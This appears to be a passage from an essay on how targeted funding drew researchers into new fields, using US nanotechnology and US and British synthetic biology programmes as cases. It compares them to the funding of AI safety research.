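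Shared instruments make it cheaper to change topic. Myers gave expensive equipment as one reason biomedical scientists need so much money to switch, and a biologist who can book time on someone else's machine avoids that cost. The National Research Council found that some centres also required students to take courses outside their main field, and that some supported only projects that joined two disciplines. Such centres can still house plenty of work that continues existing research, but they make it easier to combine disciplines in new ways.

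The facilities now look like the most durable part of the programme. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) reports a request for $1.45 billion and describes a 2025 review in which the National Academies advised Congress to rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

Biomedicine changed more than most subjects. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* says biological uses were an afterthought at first. In 2004, however, the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, started a five-year, $144 million programme on nanotechnology for finding and treating cancer. Its budget of about $29 million a year was two-thirds of what the entire NIH had planned to spend on nanotechnology in 2003. Both biologists and physical scientists applied. In the papers that Arora and colleagues studied, the share on biomedical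 and clinical uses rose from just over 5% to more than 11%.

Some of that increase must be relabelling, since a pharmacologist who had long packed drugs into tiny droplets of fat could also apply. But the "nano" prefix can't explain why the share doubled within a collection that already included papers without it. Physicists and engineers probably took up medical problems in larger numbers, and the programme's funding for that work is a likely reason.

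Scholars who study science and society are the clearest case of people entering nanotechnology because of the money. The initiative's planners wanted research on the field's social and ethical effects from the start, partly because a similar programme had seemed to help the Human Genome Project avoid public opposition, according to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*. Bennett and Sarewitz searched indexes of the social sciences and humanities and found little if any interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Scholars of science and society took it up around 2001, when federal grants appeared.

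These scholars had almost no earlier work on the subject to relabel, and they had shown no sign of starting any. The grants ranged from about $30,000 to $1.7 million and totaled roughly $10 million in the first four years, just over 1% of NSF's nanotechnology spending. This small share of the budget had the most obvious effect on what researchers studied, probably because it funded questions that hardly anyone was already working on.

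Like nanotechnology, AI safety has a broad definition, a founding community with a narrower aim, and established research groups that can easily qualify for funding. The 2015 research priorities ranged from unemployment to programs that rewrite themselves. Many of the field's early promoters worried mainly about AI far more capable than humans, but experts in verification or robotics could win grants to continue their existing work. The main difference is that Drexler never had a large funder on his side, whereas Open Philanthropy shares much of the AI safety founders' concern and can reserve money for it. Even so, its 2025 call for proposals set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, partly because such proposals are hard to judge. In nanotechnology, reviewers' preference for work they could judge helped keep research on the founding aim from being funded.

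## Synthetic biology and its research centres and networks

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design new biological systems and redesign natural ones. Like nanotechnology, it grew quickly after 2000 with government money and took in people who already did similar work. In the United States, NSF funded one large centre in 2006, with a common research plan and a student training programme. British research councils instead began with small grants to networks of existing groups, and funded a set of centres several years later.

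### Parts, devices and a chassis

Genetic engineers had been moving genes between organisms since the 1970s. Metabolic engineers altered the chemical reactions inside microbes so they produced more of a useful substance, such as a drug. Most of these projects were custom work, and each laboratory largely started afresh.

Synthetic biologists wanted biology to work more like electronics. Si and Zhao (2016), in *A brief overview of synthetic biology research programs and roadmap studies*, date the field's start to 2000, when two American groups built genetic versions of electrical circuits. One was a toggle switch made of two genes, each producing a protein that turns the other off. Whichever gene is on stays on until an outside signal flips the switch, so the cell can store one bit of information.

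NSF's summary of its 2006 award, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, describes the plan for the new centre. A *part* is a small biological component with a known function, such as a piece of DNA that turns on a gene when arsenic is present. Several parts make a *device*, such as an arsenic sensor that makes a cell glow. The device goes into a *chassis*, a sturdy bacterium whose responses are well understood. If the connections are standard, another laboratory can replace the arsenic part with one that responds to lead and keep the rest.

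Living cells make this difficult because a part that works in one cell may behave differently in another. In 2012, the UK Synthetic Biology Roadmap Coordination Group's *A synthetic biology roadmap for the UK* still listed this as a problem to solve.

Synthetic biology was never sharply separated from the older fields. Shapira, Kwon and Youtie (2017), in *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology*, suggest that metabolic engineers typically improve mechanisms a cell already has, while synthetic biologists tend to add new components. The field's most famous success, putting sweet wormwood genes into yeast to help make the malaria drug artemisinin, is hard to classify by that standard. Synthetic biologists often cite it, but Raimbault, Cointet and Joly (2016), in *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology*, point out that it relied on classical metabolic engineering.

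### One centre in the United States

NSF gave the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, $16 million for its first five years. Companies and the participating universities brought the total to $20 million, according to UCSF's *Synthetic Biology* (2006). Jay Keasling of Berkeley, who had worked on artemisinin, directed the centre, and the other founding members were at Harvard, MIT, the University of California at San Francisco and Prairie View A&M. Drew Endy, then at MIT, told MIT News that this was "the first time we've had long-term support" for the technical foundations of the field.

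NSF later renewed the grant, bringing its total commitment to $39 million over ten years, according to Si and Zhao. SynBERC had to work closely with industry, and NSF's policy was to stop funding such centres after ten years. The award covered research on risks to society, as well as two test projects: a bacterium that could seek out and attack a target, and a microbe that could make many different drugs.

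SynBERC was a "virtual" centre, so its professors stayed in their own laboratories. They shared three facilities, including a registry of standard parts, and met at retreats twice a year. By April 2015 the centre had produced 71 PhDs and 364 papers, according to Si and Zhao. In the centre's own ten-year history, *Building the Future with Biology*, Bernstein counts 89 doctorates but only 269 papers "resulting from Synberc funding". The lower paper count probably leaves out work that members did mainly with other money.

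Even 364 papers would be only about 5% of the synthetic biology publications that Shapira and colleagues found for 2006–2015. SynBERC was also a small part of American funding. Si and Zhao report that NSF was spending another $55 million a year on synthetic biology through smaller grants for projects researchers had proposed themselves. The Department of Energy committed $750 million over ten years to three bioenergy centres. One of these centres studied how poplar and switchgrass build up their tissues, which could equally count as plant science, so the national totals include some research that would fit within an older field.

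### British networks, then a roadmap

In May 2008 four British research councils announced grants for seven networks, which they hoped would form "a true synthetic biology community", according to the University of Bristol's *New projects to raise UK profile in Synthetic Biology*. PharmaTimes' *UK Research Councils invest in synthetic biology networks* (2008) gives the total as £890,991, an average of about £127,000 per network. Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* (2008) lists £107,362 for Durham and £188,180 for Edinburgh. Grants of this size can pay for meetings, travel and perhaps some pilot work, but not for a laboratory to change its research direction.

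The larger grants came later:

| Announced | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Seven networks | £0.9 million |
| 2008 | A centre at Imperial College London | £4.7 million |
| 2012 | Six large research projects | £20 million |
| From 2012 | Synthetic Biology for Growth, a national programme | £102 million |

(For the Imperial centre, the table uses the roadmap's figure. Imperial College London's *New centre will spearhead UK research in synthetic biology* (2008) gives £8 million.)

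The roadmap came out in July 2012, after six months of work and workshops with more than 70 people from universities, companies and public bodies. The panel's first recommendation was a network of research centres inside existing universities. That autumn the government promised £50 million for buildings and equipment. According to UKRI's *Synthetic Biology for Growth*, six centres received £70.5 million over five years. Most of the remaining funding went to DNA synthesis and a fund for start-ups. Two doctoral training centres got £1 million each for equipment.

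The terms favoured groups that were already well prepared. *Strategy and funding for Synthetic Biology*, a set of slides by Boyce, an official at one of the councils, gives 6 June 2013 as the launch of the full call for the first centres and 18 July as the deadline. That left applicants six weeks, half the time NSF allowed for its safe-learning programme in 2023. At least three of the six research projects from 2012 closely matched the new centres' plans: fuels and chemicals from microbes at Nottingham, engineered communities of microbes at Warwick, and biological methods for making chemicals at Manchester. The centres probably gave much of this work more money and better equipment without changing its subject.

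Boyce also reports that about 55% of British funding for synthetic biology at the time was in "responsive mode", meaning grants for ideas researchers had proposed themselves. The councils had made the subject a priority in those competitions, so applicants had a reason to mention it. Some of this 55% must have funded new work, but a biochemist could also have qualified by describing an already planned project as synthetic biology.

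Two researchers who had helped to develop the roadmap later told Research Professional News that it had lacked evidence for the economic growth it promised (*Doubts over evidence for synthetic biology plan*, 2019). By then the roadmap had led to more than £300 million of public investment.

### How many papers?

To measure the field's growth, researchers must first decide which papers belong to it. Raimbault and colleagues began with papers that mentioned "synthetic biology" and looked for other phrases typical of those papers. They added 11 phrases, such as "minimal genome" and "synthetic gene circuits", and had four experts check the list. Their search found 4,605 publications by July 2015.

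Shapira and colleagues began with 401 papers that specialist indexers had classified as synthetic biology. They took candidate keywords from these papers and from earlier studies, then tested each one against 1,000 random papers:

noise ratio = share of random papers with the keyword ÷ share of synthetic biology papers with it.

A keyword found in 4% of the random papers and 20% of the synthetic biology papers would have a ratio of 0.2. The researchers dropped all keywords with a ratio above 0.1, then added papers from specialist journals and special issues.

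They also ran their search and three others on the same database. *Synthetic Biology* (Oldham, Hall and Burton, 2012) used the narrowest search, and *From a word to a world* (Hu and Rousseau, 2015) used the broadest.

| Search | How it defines the field | Articles, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldham and colleagues | "Synthetic biology", "synthetic genome" and close variants | 2,384 |
| Raimbault and colleagues | 12 terms | 2,764 |
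| Shapira and colleagues | 15 tested terms, plus specialist journals | 5,806 |
| Hu and Rousseau | 24 terms, including "metabolic engineering" and "protein engineering" | 18,174 |

The largest count is nearly eight times the smallest, mostly because Hu and Rousseau included two established fields. If a metabolic engineer started writing "synthetic biology" in abstracts, the first three counts would rise, but the fourth would already have included that engineer.

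### Who wrote them and who paid

Raimbault and colleagues identified four kinds of work in synthetic biology by examining which papers were cited together and which words appeared together. The most central was biobrick engineering, the attempt to build with standard parts. The others were genome engineering, metabolic engineering and the creation of simple artificial cells. They concluded that some of the research in genome and metabolic engineering was existing work under a new label, and that it made the field's promises of useful products more credible.

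In 2014, 70% of the authors were counted as newcomers to the field, down from 89% in 2004. These figures don't necessarily show large-scale recruitment, because a newcomer is anyone whose name first appears in the dataset that year. That could be a doctoral student, or a professor who has done the same research for 20 years and just used one of the 12 terms for the first time.

Raimbault and colleagues identified 30 especially influential authors in synthetic biology, 25 of them in the United States, who together wrote or co-wrote 77 of the 100 papers the field cited most. They had enough information to profile 29, and nine of those belonged to SynBERC. SynBERC deserves little credit for their influence, because NSF had deliberately funded people who were already pioneers. James Collins, for example, had co-written the toggle switch paper six years before SynBERC opened.

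Journals give a rough idea of the disciplines involved. Shapira and colleagues found that the share of papers in biochemistry and molecular biology journals fell from 38% in 2000–2005 to 19% in 2011–2015. Journals on biochemical methods gained the most, largely because of *ACS Synthetic Biology*, a new journal edited by a SynBERC member. Only about 5% of articles were in engineering journals, which is surprisingly few for a field that defines itself by engineering. However, some people who published in biology journals may have trained as engineers.

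The funding acknowledgements suggest that dedicated programmes paid for only part of the field. Of 4,250 articles from 2009–2015, 80% named a funder, and 30 funders accounted for three-quarters of those. The NIH was named most often, in about 750 articles, compared with just over 615 for the NSF. The NIH funded a few synthetic biology centres, but Si and Zhao say that most of its synthetic biology grants were small and went to individual researchers. Many researchers evidently did synthetic biology with ordinary biomedical funding. The article counts don't reflect the size of each grant, and a paper that names both agencies counts for both.

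### Taking on the name

The sociologists Molyneux-Hodgson and Meyer studied a British network that they also belonged to (*Tales of Emergence*, 2009). They found that scientists and policymakers spoke of a synthetic biology community while still trying to create one. The sociologists' own involvement is a small example of recruitment, since the councils wanted the networks to address social and ethical questions and partly funded that work. American nanotechnology funding had drawn in scholars of science and society in the same way.

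A scientist could join a network and still identify with their original field. According to Times Higher Education, one aim of the networks was to develop ideas for future funding, so membership was useful even to someone who doubted that the field was new. Degelsegger-Márquez (2021) cites earlier sociologists who argued that a scientist's own laboratory and collaborators matter far more to the work than a loose wider community. If so, a professor might well use the label "synthetic biologist" in grant proposals but otherwise remain a biochemist.

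Many regard Craig Venter, whose institute built the first organism with a synthetic genome, as a founder of synthetic biology. Yet Raimbault and colleagues found no sign that he took part in the field's main community institutions, such as SynBERC, the big conferences and the student competition.

SynBERC's history includes accounts from people who did join. Roel Bovenberg of the chemical company DSM attended a retreat in 2007 and was slightly puzzled by the language of "a field I thought I understood". His company stayed involved and made the centre part of its research plans. Douglas Densmore, who now develops design software for biology, said that "making a better cell phone was not interesting to me" and that he wanted to help define a new field's basic problems. He seems to have truly changed fields from electronics, while Bovenberg seems to have found new partners for work he already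 knew. Both statements come from a book meant to celebrate the centre, so they aren't evidence of how common either experience was.

### Students, competitions and shared parts

Students often began calling their work synthetic biology as they learned how to do it. In *Synthetic biology in the making*, Gomes followed a Sheffield team in the 2014 International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition to see how beginners become part of a community. Student teams spend a summer designing and building a biological system from standard parts, then present it at a joint event. By the mid-2010s, nearly 300 teams took part each year, and SynBERC was the largest sponsor. Undergraduates have no earlier research to relabel as synthetic biology, so those who stay in the field are new recruits, though a summer project may not lead to a career.

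Bensaude Vincent (2013), in *Discipline building in synthetic biology*, describes conferences, journals and courses as "community making devices" that stabilise a field once a few people have started it. Two measurements by Raimbault and colleagues suggest that these devices worked. First, the largest group of authors connected by joint papers, directly or through others, made up a steadily growing share of all authors from 2008. That share reached 51% in 2015, though around 80% is normal in the life sciences. If old groups had only changed their vocabulary, they would mostly have appeared in the data as separate clusters. Second, 48 of the 100 works the field cited most were themselves synthetic biology papers, so researchers had built up a literature of their own.

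It is harder to say how much of this SynBERC caused. Its history features Ginkgo Bioworks, which one of the centre's investigators founded with four former students in 2008. But the centre was only two years old then, so the students had very likely chosen the field before it opened. The competition also began before the centre, in 2004. SynBERC seems to have sped up the growth of a community that was already forming, and it probably had the most influence on students who arrived after 2006.

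### One centre or many small grants

Like the British networks, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round gave modest sums to many existing groups. Open Philanthropy's support for the Berkeley AI centre was closer to NSF's approach.

SynBERC's main advantage for recruitment was the length of its funding. A doctorate takes about five years, so a professor with a three-year grant can't promise to fund a student's whole thesis on a new topic. NSF's money lasted long enough for two generations of students, who met twice a year, had their own association and could see that others were building careers on the same problems. Susan Marqusee of Berkeley said that everyone in her laboratory benefited, including those whose projects had nothing to do with SynBERC, and that many went on to work in synthetic biology. A lone student on a small AI safety grant, in a laboratory that mostly does something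 else, has neither long-term funding nor a similar community of peers.

A centre also depends heavily on the funder's first choice of people. If NSF had backed the wrong professors or the wrong idea of a standard part, it would have trained dozens of students in the wrong approach. Small grants spread that risk and help a funder find out who is interested. Bristol, Edinburgh and Nottingham all led British networks in 2008, and each later hosted one of the six large centres. The networks may have prepared them for this, or the councils may have picked strong universities twice. Either way, the networks were a cheap way to look for candidates, at £890,991, before the councils spent £70.5 million.

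Students also need places to continue working in the field after their training. When NSF's support ended in 2016, SynBERC's members set up a non-profit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, to keep the community together. By then the research itself had plenty of other funding. Shapira and colleagues cite an estimate of $820 million in American public funding from 2008 to 2014, three-fifths of it from DARPA. A centre for a neglected part of AI safety theory might train students just as well and still lose them if its funder is the only one supporting the subject.

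Nobody seems to have measured what SynBERC's students would have studied without it. Researchers could count dissertations, as Dugoua did for energy research, to compare thesis topics in the members' laboratories before and after 2006 with those in similar laboratories that never joined. The same comparison would work for the AI centre at Berkeley.
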